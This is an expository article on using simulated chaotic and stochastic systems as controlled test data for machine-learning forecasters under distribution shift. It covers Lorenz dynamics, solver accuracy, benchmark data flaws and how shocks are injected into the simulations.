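# Chaotic and Stochastic Systems as Test Data for Machine Learning under Controlled Distribution Shift

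## What is tested, and why with a known system

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's next values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next week's infections, from its recent ones. Machine-learning models now do much of this work. They learn regularities in past data, so it is unclear how they will behave when those regularities change. Researchers can test this with a simulated system. They write down its equations, generate data from them, change the system by a chosen amount at a chosen time, and measure the effect on the forecasts.

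*Ellipsoidal time series forecasting* (Wang, 2026) tested forecasting models on the Lorenz system with and without a change in its parameters. The system consists of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of air heated from below. Wang simulated 35,999 steps and trained several models on the first 70% of them. Each model had to predict 336 steps (the horizon) from the previous 336 (the context window). In a second simulation, all three parameters rose by 0.4% to 1.3% halfway through the training data, so the models trained on both versions of the system and were tested on the later one. For Fern, Wang's own model, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and truth) was 21.7 without the change and 25.2 with it. For TimeMixer, a competing neural network, it rose from 43.2 to 52.1. For DLinear, a simple linear model, it fell from 76.6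 to 70.7.

Each Lorenz coordinate varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about 8 or a little more, so a forecaster that always predicted the mean would have a mean squared error somewhere between 64 and 80. DLinear did no better than that in either run, so it had no skill to lose, and the fall in its error does not mean that the change helped it. Judging whether an error is large, or whether a 1% change matters, requires knowing how the system itself behaves.

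### The Lorenz system

The equations are

$$\dot{x} = \sigma y - \sigma x, \qquad \dot{y} = \rho x - xz - y, \qquad \dot{z} = -\beta z + xy,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change in time. In Lorenz's model $x$ is the speed at which the air turns over, $y$ the temperature difference between rising and sinking air, and $z$ the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line.

The parameter $\sigma$ measures the fluid's viscosity relative to its ability to conduct heat, and it sets how quickly $x$ follows $y$. The parameter $\beta$ comes from the proportions of the fluid layer and sets how quickly $z$ decays. The parameter $\rho$ measures the strength of the heating and affects the motion most. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\beta = 8/3$, all motion dies out if $\rho$ is below 1. Between 1 and about 24.74, the system has two stable steady states, at $x = y = \pm\sqrt{\beta(\rho -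 1)}$ and $z = \rho - 1$, which represent fluid rolling steadily in one direction or the other. Above 24.74 neither state is stable, and at $\rho = 28$, the value Lorenz used, the motion never settles or repeats.

A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the kind of long-run behaviour changes. Wang's test raised $\rho$ from 28 to 28.1, well above the bifurcation at 24.74. Lowering it from 28 to 20 would have crossed the bifurcation, and the irregular motion would eventually have settled into steady rolling.

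The three numbers $(x, y, z)$ at one moment are the system's state, a point in three-dimensional space. Over time, this point traces a path called a trajectory. The equations contain no randomness, so each state has exactly one future and two different trajectories never cross. An attractor is the set of states towards which trajectories settle. For $\rho$ below 1 it is a single point. For $\rho = 28$ it is the well-known butterfly, which has two thin wings, each wound around one of the old resting states (now at $x = y = \pm 8.49$, $z = 27$). The trajectory circles in one wing for a while and then moves to the other.

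The invariant measure is the long-run share of time that the system spends in each part of its attractor. Part of it follows directly from the equations, which stay the same when $x$ and $y$ both change sign. Over a long enough run, the system therefore spends half its time with $x$ positive and half with $x$ negative. This holds for practically any starting point, so someone can know a good deal about the system's distant future without knowing its current state.

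*Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) defines chaos as motion that stays within bounds and has at least one positive Lyapunov exponent. The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. Two copies of the system that start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart are roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ apart after a time $t$, as long as the gap remains small compared with the attractor. For the Lorenz system at its usual parameters, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives $\lambda = 0.906$. The inverse of $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov time, in which the gap grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). For this system it is 1.10 time units, or 110 steps of Wang's simulation, which advances by 0.01 per step. A horizon of 336 steps is therefore about three Lyapunov times, over which a small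 error grows about 21-fold.

Lecture notes from the University of Warwick turn this growth into a prediction horizon. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of $a$ and starts with an error of $\delta_0$, the forecast stays usable for about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{\delta_0}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a starting error of 0.001, the horizon is 7.6 time units. Cutting the starting error to $10^{-15}$, a trillionfold improvement, extends it only to 38. Long forecasts of a chaotic system therefore need extremely precise starting values. This limit is sometimes overstated, as when Wang describes exact prediction 720 steps ahead, about 6.5 Lyapunov times, as provably impossible. Errors grow about 680-fold over that stretch, so someone who knows the equations and the present state to within 0.001 would still be off by less than 1 on an attractor some 40 units wide.

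### A system driven by chance

A stochastic process is unpredictable for a different reason. The standard example is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a single quantity $X$ that drifts back towards an average $\mu$ while random pushes knock it about:

$$dX = \theta(\mu - X)\,dt + s\,dW.$$

The first term is the pull towards the average, and $dW$ is a random push drawn afresh from a bell curve at every instant. Wang uses $\theta = 0.2$, $\mu = 0$ and $s = 0.3$. If two copies start apart and receive the same pushes, the gap between them shrinks as $e^{-0.2t}$, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative and an error in the current state fades. The uncertainty comes entirely from future pushes.

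For this process the best possible forecast is a formula. A time $h$ ahead, it is $\mu + (X - \mu)e^{-\theta h}$, and its expected squared error is

$$\frac{s^2}{2\theta}\left(1 - e^{-2\theta h}\right),$$

which levels off at 0.225 for Wang's values. No measuring instrument and no neural network can get below that on average. In the Lorenz system without noise the corresponding floor is zero, at least for someone who knows the state exactly.

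Chaos and randomness can also combine to make a system unpredictable. Process noise is randomness that drives the system itself, while observation noise affects only the measurements. In a chaotic system, process noise keeps adding small errors, which the chaos amplifies. Durstewitz and colleagues started three noisy simulations of the same Lorenz system from the same state. With 1% noise the runs soon diverged, and with 10% they call prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless.

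### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data used to test it. In a dynamical system, it can occur even when the equations stay the same. For example, a model trained only on the right wing of the Lorenz attractor is tested on new states when the trajectory crosses to the left wing. A change in the equations, such as a different value of $\rho$, can also cause a shift.

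New states and a change in $\rho$ are worth distinguishing because a model needs different abilities to handle them. A model that had recovered the exact equations would handle new states, but its predictions would still be wrong after a change in $\rho$ unless it could also infer the new value from the context window.

Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, tested how models handle changes in the starting values and in a parameter of the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a two-variable model of a firing nerve cell. They rescaled all series to a common range so that no model could fail merely because the values were larger. A recurrent neural network trained on starting voltages between 2 and 10 had a typical error of 0.079 on new series from that range and 0.152 on series starting between 0 and 2. They then varied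 the parameter $c$, which governs how fast the second variable reacts. After training on values of $c$ between 1.5 and 5, the network had an error of 0.093 inside that range and 0.738 on values between 0.5 and 1.5.

So the error doubled in one case and grew eightfold in the other. The difference is suggestive, but a shift in voltage and a shift in $c$ have no common unit, and a wider gap in voltages might have raised the error just as much. A more informative comparison is with a method that starts from the true equations and estimates only their unknown parameters and hidden starting values, separately for each series. Its error hardly changed when $c$ left the training range (0.059 inside, 0.058 outside), so the context window contained the information needed for a good forecast, but the network failed to use it.

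Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, made a similar distinction a year earlier. They examined separately how networks perform when the training data cover only part of the state space, and whether networks can learn how an external force affects the system.

This distinction is less clear when a system has more than one attractor. Between $\rho \approx 24.06$ and $24.74$, the Lorenz equations have both a chaotic attractor and two stable resting states, and the starting point decides which one a trajectory reaches. If the training data include only trajectories that come to rest, they contain no evidence that the same equations also produce chaos. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) therefore defines distribution shift as a difference in dynamics between the part of the state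 space that the training data cover and the part under test, whether or not the equations change. Among changes to the rule, Durstewitz and colleagues consider those that carry the system across a bifurcation much harder to predict than a "mere" distribution shift, because the new behaviour may have no counterpart in the training data. By that standard, Wang's change of $\rho$ from 28 to 28.1 is a mild test.

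### What a historical record cannot settle

Most published comparisons of forecasting models use historical data. Suppose that a region's electricity demand starts to behave differently in March, and that after March model A beats model B by 5%. Model A may be better at coping with change, or it may have been lucky that spring. Nobody can rerun March to find out, and usually nobody recorded whether the change came from, say, a new factory, a new tariff or a broken meter. *Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) argues that history is one realised path among many that could have occurred, so winning on it shows success on one instance of non-stationarity (statistical behaviour that changes over time), which people then mistake for a general ability to handle it. The paper calls such robustness claims "fundamentally unfalsifiable".

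That last step is a little too strong. Repeated failures on different real series count against a model, whatever the reason for each one. But it seems right that we can't tell from the record alone which kind of change a model withstands, or how large a change, so its defenders can always blame the data when it fails.

Even standard benchmarks can contain faulty data. ETT, a common test for long-range forecasting, is a set of load and temperature readings from electricity transformers in China. Wang examined two of its hourly series, ETTh1 and ETTh2, and found sensors that had evidently stuck. In ETTh2, the value −31.46 appears about 250 times within roughly a week, and 88.29 appears about 10,000 times over months. Zeros make up 22% and 33% of two of the seven columns in ETTh2, and more than nine in ten of those zeros come in unbroken runs. Some might be genuine readings, but nothing in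 the file distinguishes them from faults. ETTh1 is much cleaner, with under 3% zeros in every column.

Many zeros like these in a benchmark add noise to the scores and also bias them toward models that smooth everything, as a toy series from the same paper shows. In the series 100, 101, 102, 103, 0, 105, the zero is a dropout. A forecast that gets the trend exactly right, from 100 to 105, has a mean squared error of 1,803 because of that single point. A flat line at the average, 85.2, misses the trend but has a lower error of 1,453.

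Wang's third complaint concerns early stopping. Training a neural network takes many passes through the data, called epochs. The usual practice is to watch the error on a separate validation set, keep the version with the lowest error, and stop when it no longer improves. On ETTh1 Wang recorded both validation and test errors after the first epoch and again after the sixth:

| Model | Validation, epoch 1 | Validation, epoch 6 | Test, epoch 1 | Test, epoch 6 |
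| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST | 6.49 | 9.24 | 6.85 | 6.21 |
| TimeMixer | 6.28 | 9.51 | 7.38 | 7.34 |
| Fern | 8.24 | 12.10 | 18.88 | 5.51 |
| DLinear | 7.12 | 6.22 | 7.79 | 7.39 |

For the three more flexible models, validation error rises by 40% to 50% while test error falls. Wang attributes this to slow drift, which leaves the validation period more similar to the end of the training period than to the test period. Early stopping would keep those three models at epoch 1 and DLinear at epoch 6, which puts Fern last by a wide margin. Fern comes first if all four models run to epoch 6.

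Wang invented Fern and has a stake in the second ranking, and choosing an epoch for its low test error would also be unfair. Still, the order of the models depends on a training detail that has little to do with forecasting. In separate runs, averaged over four horizons and four random seeds, the four models had errors between 6.60 and 7.04 on ETTh1, and the top two differed by 0.02, with standard errors above 0.1. On the Rössler system, another chaotic system of three equations, their errors ranged from 0.04 to 11.64.

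Better sensors would fix the zeros and the stuck values, but there would still be only one March, which is the stronger argument for simulation. When the data-generating process is a known equation with known parameters and noise, an experimenter can produce as many alternative histories as needed. Gilpin (2021), in *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelking*, lists what this allows: series of any length and sampling rate, new starting states, more or less noise, and altered parameters. Claims about robustness can then be specific enough for others to check, such as a limit on how much the error rises when $\rho$ goes from 28 to 28.1 at step 12,600. The equations also determine the best forecast that anyone could make from the same context window, so experimenters can compare a model with that forecast as well as with other models. Wang compares such benchmarks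 to software tests and wind tunnels. Whether success on them carries over to real data is a separate question.

Knowing the equations makes it possible to simulate many histories, but a study may still use only one. Wang's shock experiments average over two random seeds and appear to use a single simulated trajectory for each scenario. Unlike with real-world data, anyone who doubts the result can generate another trajectory.

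Lorenz developed his system to study convection, but neural network researchers gradually adopted it as a practice task and kept using it as the field changed. Roberts (2019) reviews this history in *Neural Networks for Lorenz Map Prediction*. In a small early test of a changed rule, *Phase space learning with neural networks* (2020) trained a network on Lorenz data with $\rho$ between 1 and 20, which excluded the values above 24.7 where the resting states lose their stability. Gilpin worried that relying so heavily on single systems would produce results that do not generalise, and assembled 131 chaotic systems from the published literature. Across them, the largest Lyapunov exponent was a good guide to how badly the best of 16 forecasting methods would do. In those forecasting tests, the equations stayed the same from training to test and only the starting state differed. Wang's benchmark,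 first circulated in 2025, introduced deliberate shocks to the parameters and the state, and in March 2026 Wang added measured amounts of noise. Forecasting beyond the range of parameters in the training data remains difficult. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) call it "essentially unresolved" in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, and report a redesigned model that can predict behaviour on the far side of a tipping point without retraining.

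## Generating the data: equations, solvers and numerical accuracy

The Lorenz system and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process cover only two kinds of unpredictability. Wang's benchmark adds eight more systems, all standard in the dynamics or statistics literature, and each is hard to forecast for a different reason. The parameter values below are the benchmark's settings before any change to the system.

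### Deterministic systems

The Rössler system is the gentlest of the chaotic ones:

$$\dot{x} = -y - z, \qquad \dot{y} = x + ay, \qquad \dot{z} = b + z(x - c).$$

The Rössler system's only nonlinear term is $zx$. With $a = b = 0.2$ and $c = 5.7$, the state spirals outwards in the $x$–$y$ plane until $z$ spikes, then returns to the plane near the centre. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.07, so the Lyapunov time is roughly 14 time units. At Wang's step of 0.01, a horizon of 336 steps covers about a quarter of a Lyapunov time, compared with three for the Lorenz system. A low error on the Rössler system is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast chaotic dynamics.

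Chua's circuit is an electronic circuit that Leon Chua designed to behave chaotically:

$$\dot{x} = \alpha(y - x) - \alpha h(x), \qquad \dot{y} = x + z - y, \qquad \dot{z} = -\beta y.$$

The function $h$ is piecewise linear, with slope $m_0 = -8/7$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 and slope $m_1 = -5/7$ outside that range. The other parameters are $\alpha = 15.6$ and $\beta = 28$. Within each of the three regions the equations are linear, and a linear system cannot be chaotic, so the chaos comes entirely from trajectories crossing the boundaries at $x = \pm 1$. The attractor has two scrolls, around steady states at $x = \pm 1.5$. The system is difficult for a model because the equations change abruptly at the boundaries.

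Both of these systems have three variables. Lorenz-96, a toy model of weather around a circle of latitude, can have any number:

$$\dot{x}_j = F - x_j + x_{j-1}\,(x_{j+1} - x_{j-2}), \qquad j = 1, \dots, d,$$

where the sites form a ring. The constant $F$ supplies energy, the term $-x_j$ drains it, and the products pass it between neighbours without changing the total. Raising $d$ adds dimensions to the chaos while the rule at each site stays the same. Wang uses $F = 8$ and only six sites, so this version hardly tests high-dimensional forecasting.

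The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a whole curve, such as a flame front, that changes over time. In its standard form it is

$$u_t = -u\,u_x - u_{xx} - \nu u_{xxxx},$$

where the subscripts mark derivatives in time and space. A small wave with wavenumber $k$ grows at the rate $k^2 - \nu k^4$, so long waves grow, short ones die out, and the term $u\,u_x$ carries energy from the long to the short. Wang sets $\nu = 1$ on a ring of length 22 with 64 grid points. Only the three longest waves that fit on this ring can grow. A model therefore faces 64 variables whose behaviour depends on far fewer, and a good one would discover that. Wang lists these settings in the 2026 benchmark but reports no forecasts for the equation.

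### Systems with built-in randomness

The double-well process is a single quantity with two stable values:

$$dX = (aX - X^3)\,dt + s\,dW.$$

Without noise, $X$ would settle at $\sqrt{a}$ or $-\sqrt{a}$, depending on the sign of its starting value. With noise, it fluctuates around one of these values and may occasionally cross to the other. Over a long run that spends equal time near each, the mean is zero, where the process spends almost no time. A model that predicts the long-run mean when its uncertainty is high will do badly here, but on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process the same prediction is close to optimal at long horizons.

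The switching linear process alternates between two simple rules:

$$x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q_i),$$

where $i$ is 1 or 2. Under rule 1, $A = 0.9$ and the noise variance $Q$ is 0.05. Under rule 2, $A = 0.98$ and $Q = 0.35$. The process keeps its current rule with a probability of 0.94 or 0.95 at each step, so a stretch under one rule lasts 17 or 20 steps on average. The forecaster sees only $x$ and has to infer the current rule from how large the recent movements were. This switching is part of the data-generating process and occurs throughout the training data, so by itself it is not a distribution shift.

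In the seasonal autoregressive process, a regular cycle drives a quantity that also depends on its own last value:

$$x_t = a_t \cos(2\pi t/S) + \phi x_{t-1} + s\varepsilon_t.$$

With a period $S$ of 24, an amplitude $a_t$ of 1, $\phi = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, the cycle accounts for about 97% of the variance. This system is the one in the benchmark most like hourly electricity demand, and it should be easy for most models to forecast.

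GARCH(1,1), a standard model of financial returns, is the opposite case:

$$x_t = \sigma_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha x_{t-1}^2 + \beta \sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

Each GARCH return is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best point forecast is always zero. Only the size of the movements is predictable. With $\omega = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the variance averages 0.25, and after a volatile period its expected excess over that average halves in about 17 steps. A test that scores only point forecasts doesn't measure whether a model has learned this, so GARCH is useful mainly for checking a model's stated uncertainty.

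### From equations to a series

To produce a series, the experimenter first chooses the parameters. Wang fixes one set for each scenario. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (Schötz, White and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the Lorenz system. The first uses the usual parameters, the second draws them at random around the usual values for each series, and the third varies them with the system's state according to a randomly drawn smooth function. The original equations are quadratic, which favours methods that fit polynomials, and the third version removes that advantage.

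A trajectory that starts away from the attractor takes some time to reach it, and experimenters usually discard this burn-in period. For the Lorenz system at $\rho = 28$, a burn-in of one or two time units is enough, since any cloud of starting states shrinks in volume about 860,000-fold per time unit. But for $\rho$ somewhat below 24, a trajectory can wander chaotically for a long time before coming to rest, so a short burn-in would leave chaotic-looking data from a system with no chaotic attractor. Gilpin excludes such transient chaos from his collection and supplies a starting state on the attractor for every system.

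A solver then turns the equations into numbers. The usual one for deterministic systems is the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4. To advance a state $x_n$ by a step $h$ under the equation $\dot{x} = f(x)$, it computes four slopes,

$$k_1 = f(x_n), \quad k_2 = f(x_n + \tfrac{h}{2}k_1), \quad k_3 = f(x_n + \tfrac{h}{2}k_2), \quad k_4 = f(x_n + hk_3),$$

and moves along their weighted average:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \tfrac{h}{6}(k_1 + 2k_2 + 2k_3 + k_4).$$

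Halving the step cuts the error at a given early time about 16-fold. The simpler Euler method uses only $k_1$, and halving its step merely halves the error. For stochastic equations the usual solver is the Euler–Maruyama method, which adds a random push to each Euler step:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n + f(X_n)\,h + s\sqrt{h}\,\xi_n,$$

where $\xi_n$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The square root is there because the variances of independent pushes add up, so the total variance over a given time doesn't depend on the number of steps.

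Some equations need a special solver. On Wang's grid for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the shortest wave decays at a rate of about 6,900 per time unit. RK4 becomes unstable when the decay rate multiplied by the step exceeds about 2.8. At Wang's step of 0.01 the product is 69, so an RK4 simulation would diverge almost immediately. Wang uses ETDRK4, a variant of RK4 that avoids this instability by integrating the linear terms exactly.

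The solver's step need not equal the sampling interval, the time between recorded values. Wang records every solver step, while Schötz and colleagues run ten RK4 steps for each recorded value. They do this because, with one Euler step per recorded value, each Lorenz state would be an exact quadratic polynomial of the previous one, and a method that fits polynomials could perfectly recover the solver's update rule rather than the true Lorenz dynamics. Recording every RK4 step, as Wang does, carries a milder form of this risk, because a single RK4 step on the Lorenz equations is also a polynomial, of degree up to 16. This probably makes no difference to a neural network, but it could affect a comparison with polynomial methods.

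Even with the finer solver, a sixth-degree polynomial fitted to 10,000 noise-free Lorenz states forecast about as accurately as an RK4 solver that used the true equations and started from a state with nine significant digits. Schötz and colleagues store their data with eight digits after the decimal point, so this rounding had become one of the main limits on accuracy.

The sampling interval also affects how hard it is to forecast a given number of steps ahead. With a step of 0.001 instead of 0.01, a 336-step forecast of the Lorenz system would cover only 0.3 Lyapunov times, and almost any smooth extrapolation would look accurate. Horizons measured in steps are therefore not comparable between systems. To make them comparable, Gilpin aligns all systems to the same dominant timescale. He identifies each system's dominant timescale by comparing its series with phase-scrambled copies to find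 which rhythms are unlikely to be due to chance.

Irregular sampling makes the task harder and can change how the methods rank. When Schötz and colleagues drew the intervals between observations at random, a method that fits smooth curves with Gaussian processes came first on all three noise-free versions of the Lorenz system. With constant intervals, it had ranked 16th, 17th and 13th out of 33. When they combined random intervals with measurement noise, no method beat a very simple baseline on the third version. The baseline finds the most similar past state and copies what followed it.

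Wang computes the chaotic series in double precision (about 16 significant digits) and converts them to single precision (about seven) for the models. In the Lorenz system, the conversion introduces an error of roughly one millionth, which takes about 15 time units to grow to 1. The longest horizon in those tests is 7.2 time units, so the conversion does not limit the forecasts. In pilot runs, Wang found materially larger errors for all models when the data stayed in double precision. Wang gives no reason for this, and the lost digits can hardly explain the difference.

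The last step is to divide the data. In the shock experiments, Wang uses the first 70% for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 10% for testing. For the Lorenz system this leaves 3,600 test steps, enough for ten horizons of 336 steps that do not overlap. Sliding the window one step at a time produces thousands of forecasts, but neighbouring windows share most of their values, so these forecasts provide far less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Schötz and colleagues instead test on 100 separately generated trajectories, so they can attach confidence intervals to their results. They also give every method the exact current state, even when the past measurements are noisy. This isolates forecasting from the problem of estimating the current state, but makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

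### In what sense the simulated path is true

Double precision leaves a relative rounding error of about $10^{-16}$ in each operation. In a chaotic system such an error grows like any other. An error of $10^{-16}$ in the Lorenz system reaches 8, the standard deviation of a coordinate, after

$$\frac{1}{0.906}\ln\frac{8}{10^{-16}} \approx 43$$

time units. Wang's Lorenz series lasts 360. For most of its length, then, the path has nothing to do with the exact solution from its starting point.

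The solver's error makes the separation come sooner. One RK4 step of 0.01 has an error of roughly $10^{-7}$, which grows as large as the attractor's typical swings in only about 20 time units. Dividing the step by ten cuts the error about 10,000-fold but delays the separation by only 10 time units. In 2007, Joao Teixeira and colleagues measured how long simulations of simplified atmospheric models stay close to each other when run with different time steps.

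Extreme precision can push the limit much further. In 2014, Shijun Liao and a co-author published a reliable solution of the Lorenz equations up to time 10,000. By the growth formula, errors multiply by about $10^{3935}$ over that time, so the computation needs roughly 4,000 digits.

A forecasting test needs far less accuracy than this. Each forecast concerns one window, and the future part only has to follow from the earlier part by the known equations. Over a context window and horizon of 336 steps each, the accumulated solver error in the Lorenz system is around a hundredth or less, which is negligible next to the errors of the models in Wang's comparison.

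The long path has a different justification, called shadowing. A computed path is a chain of short, nearly exact pieces with a tiny jump between each piece and the next. For uniformly hyperbolic chaotic systems, in which the stretching and squeezing directions stay clearly separated everywhere, mathematicians have proved that some exact trajectory with a slightly different starting state stays close to the whole chain. In such a system, the computed path closely approximates a real trajectory, even though it does not correctly predict where its own starting point leads.

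The Lorenz system is not in this class, because its attractor includes a steady state at the origin that disrupts the uniform pattern. Shadowing is still plausible over long finite stretches, but the general theorem does not guarantee it, so it has to be checked for particular stretches. Even shadowing would not prove that the computed path is typical, because the exact trajectory it follows could in principle be an unusual one that spends misleading shares of its time in different parts of the attractor.

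Low precision can produce clearly atypical paths. A computer can represent only finitely many states, so a deterministic simulation must eventually revisit a state and then repeat the same cycle forever. In double precision this usually takes too long to matter, but with 16-bit numbers it can happen early enough to replace chaos with a spurious cycle. Wang cites 2023 work by Milan Klöwer and colleagues on such cycles and on stochastic rounding, which breaks the repetition by rounding up or down at random.

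The solver, together with its step size and precision, is itself a rule that turns each state into the next, and the data are the exact output of that rule. When the step is small, the rule agrees with the equation closely enough that the difference rarely matters, but when it is large, the two can describe different processes.

### When the step is too large: the double well

Wang's double-well series, for example, uses $a = 1.5$, $s = 0.25$ and an Euler–Maruyama step of $h = 0.5$. The following recalculation uses those settings, but Wang does not report its result.

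Near a well, the pull back towards it is proportional to the distance, with a rate of $2a = 3$. For the stated equation, the variance around the well is therefore about

$$\frac{s^2}{4a} = \frac{0.0625}{6} \approx 0.010.$$

The solver turns a deviation $u$ from the well into $(1 - 2ah)u$ plus a random push of variance $s^2h$. With $h = 0.5$ this is $-0.5u$ plus a push of variance 0.03125. The variance $V$ settles where $V = 0.25V + 0.03125$, which gives

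$$V = \frac{0.03125}{0.75} \approx 0.042,$$

four times the value for the equation. In general the solver inflates the variance by a factor of $1/(1 - ah)$. A step of 0.01 would have kept the excess to 1.5%.

The minus sign in $-0.5u$ means that each step overshoots the well, so a value above the well tends to be followed by one below it. Values half a time unit apart have a correlation of about +0.22 in the stated process but about −0.5 in the simulated one. A model that learned the stated equation perfectly would therefore tend to predict the next value on the wrong side of the well.

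The published errors fit the simulated process. All four pretrained models in Wang's comparison have a mean squared error of 0.047 on the unchanged double well, at horizons of both 64 and 192 steps. That is more than four times the variance of the stated process, but only slightly above the 0.042 that the linear calculation gives for the simulated process. The linear calculation ignores the curvature of the wells, which by a rough estimate raises the simulated variance to nearly 0.05, about enough to explain the difference.

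The simulation also changes how often $X$ crosses between the wells. By the standard formula for escape over a barrier, the stated process crosses about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ times per time unit, so fewer than one in 10,000 runs of Wang's length would contain a crossing. In the simulation, a strong push away from the other well can carry $X$ above 1.87, and the next Euler step then overshoots to the other side of zero. This should happen roughly once in every 5,000 to 10,000 steps, so a run of 25,000 steps may contain a few crossings that the equation would almost never produce.

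The data can still be used to compare models, because all models are tested on the same series and their ranking on it is as valid as on any other. But the ground truth is the simulated map, so anyone computing the optimal forecast must start from it. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck series, which also uses a step of 0.5, has the same problem to a much smaller degree. Its long-run variance is 0.237 instead of the 0.225 that the equation implies.

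### Collections of generators

Several groups have packaged such systems for reuse. Gilpin's collection of chaotic systems, dysts, provides runnable code for each system, a reference to the original publication and 16 precomputed trajectories. These cover every combination of coarse or fine sampling, training or test data, one or several variables, and the presence or absence of process noise. For each system, Gilpin used the published reports to work out by hand the parameters and starting states that reproduce the chaos, and he names this as the main obstacle to adding more systems. The collection also lists calculated properties such as the Lyapunov exponents. The exponents can be used to check the code, since a continuous chaotic system must have at least one positive exponent and exactly one that is zero.

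DeebLorenz, the collection by Schötz and colleagues, covers only their three versions of the Lorenz system but has many more series for each. Each version is sampled at constant or random intervals, with or without observation noise. Every combination has ten repetitions for tuning the models and 100 for testing them, with about 10,000 training values per series. The ready-made dysts series used in the same study have 1,000 training values and one test series per system, so results are statistically robust only when averaged over many systems, and the average depends on which systems the collection includes. The check for chaos is looser in DeebLorenz, where Schötz and colleagues write only that the systems with randomly drawn functions all appear to be chaotic.

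The newest collection, *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026), is broader and includes chaos as one mechanism among many. It is an open-source library of 32 generators. Nineteen implement named mechanisms from the literature, including the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, GARCH, a switching autoregression and a chaotic generator that offers the Lorenz system. Others imitate particular kinds of data, such as energy load or vital signs, and four come from work on training corpora for pretrained models.

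SynForecast is designed mainly to let an experimenter change one thing at a time. The library generates a base series, then applies jumps, anomalies or gaps to it. Each disturbance uses its own stream of random numbers, so switching one on does not change the base series or the other disturbances. A level shift in SynForecast raises the recorded values without affecting the process behind them, whereas changing a parameter in the Lorenz equations alters the system itself and its whole later path.

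Sprangers and colleagues test this separation automatically for all 32 generators. Switching on a disturbance must leave every value it does not touch identical to the last bit. They added the test because, before version 0.2.0, six generators drew all disturbances from a single random stream. Enabling one disturbance could therefore alter another, and a comparison meant to isolate one change would have contained two. Another test checks that the output is the same with one processor worker as with four. They also warn that results may differ between versions of the underlying numerical software, and advise recording the versions along with a digital fingerprint of the data. This matters for chaotic systems because a difference in the last digit eventually produces a different path.

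The authors, who work for the company that develops SynForecast, compared it with 11 other generators and found that none of the 11 fully met more than two of their four requirements. Those requirements were SynForecast's own design goals, and the authors scored the other generators by reading code and documentation, without running anything.

Bit-for-bit tests would miss the error in Wang's double-well series, because the same seed gives the same path every time. To catch it, a test has to compare the output with a known property of the equation, such as the variance of 0.010 around each well. Such properties are often available for mechanisms with a published model. SynForecast's five imitations of real-world data have no published model to compare with, so the tests can only confirm that the generators behave as their designers intended.

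## Injecting shocks, drifts and regime switches

Once a simulation is accurate enough, an experimenter can change its equations partway through and see how the forecasts respond. Wang treats the type, timing and size of the change as experimental variables. All three need to be chosen deliberately, because a change can multiply a model's published error or leave every digit of it the same, depending on when the change happens and how the model prepares its inputs.

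### Types of change

Some changes leave the equations unchanged. The experimenter can start the test trajectory in a new region, such as one wing of the Lorenz attractor when the training data covered only the other. A state shock moves the current state at a chosen time during the run, without changing the parameters.

A parameter shock changes the equations in a single step. Wang calls this "parameter drift", although the values jump. In a gradual drift, the parameter changes slightly at every step, for example as $\rho(t) = \rho_0 - \varepsilon t$. Wang's seasonal process has a setting for a slowly changing amplitude, but none of the published shock scenarios uses it. A regime replacement abandons the current trajectory and continues with another, which may have a new starting point, new parameters or both.

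Random switching becomes a distribution shift only if the experimenter changes the switching probabilities or the rules. Wang's shock to the switching linear process does both, raising the share of time under rule 1 from 45% to 67% and the noise variance under that rule from 0.05 to 0.5. Rule 1 goes from being the less noisy of the two rules to the noisier one, so a model that has learned to associate small movements with rule 1 will misidentify the active rule.

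The experimenter can also change only the noise. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, increasing the noise strength $s$ does not change the best point forecast, because its formula does not contain $s$. Only the model's stated uncertainty can show whether it has adjusted to the change.

Newer generators control several of these changes separately. *Dynamic Linear Coregionalization for Realistic Synthetic Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes one that produces 160 related series at a time. One dataset varies the drift, another the maximum lag between series (0 to 8 steps), and another the number of regimes (2 to 6). *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) changes a known generator's parameters and checks whether the forecasts keep the pattern of the input. For some settings of a regime-switching generator, the forecasts from both pretrained models in that study lost the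 pattern.

### When the change happens

If the change happens well inside the training data and the test data come entirely from the later regime, the model has had a chance to learn both regimes before the test. It has to recognise from the context window which regime applies, or at least keep the older data from distorting what it learned from the newer data.

When the regime changes at the boundary between training and test, the training data contain no examples of the new regime. The model's only information about it comes from the context window, so the test measures whether the model can infer an unfamiliar rule from a short stretch of data. A model that applies what it learned in training regardless of the context will fail.

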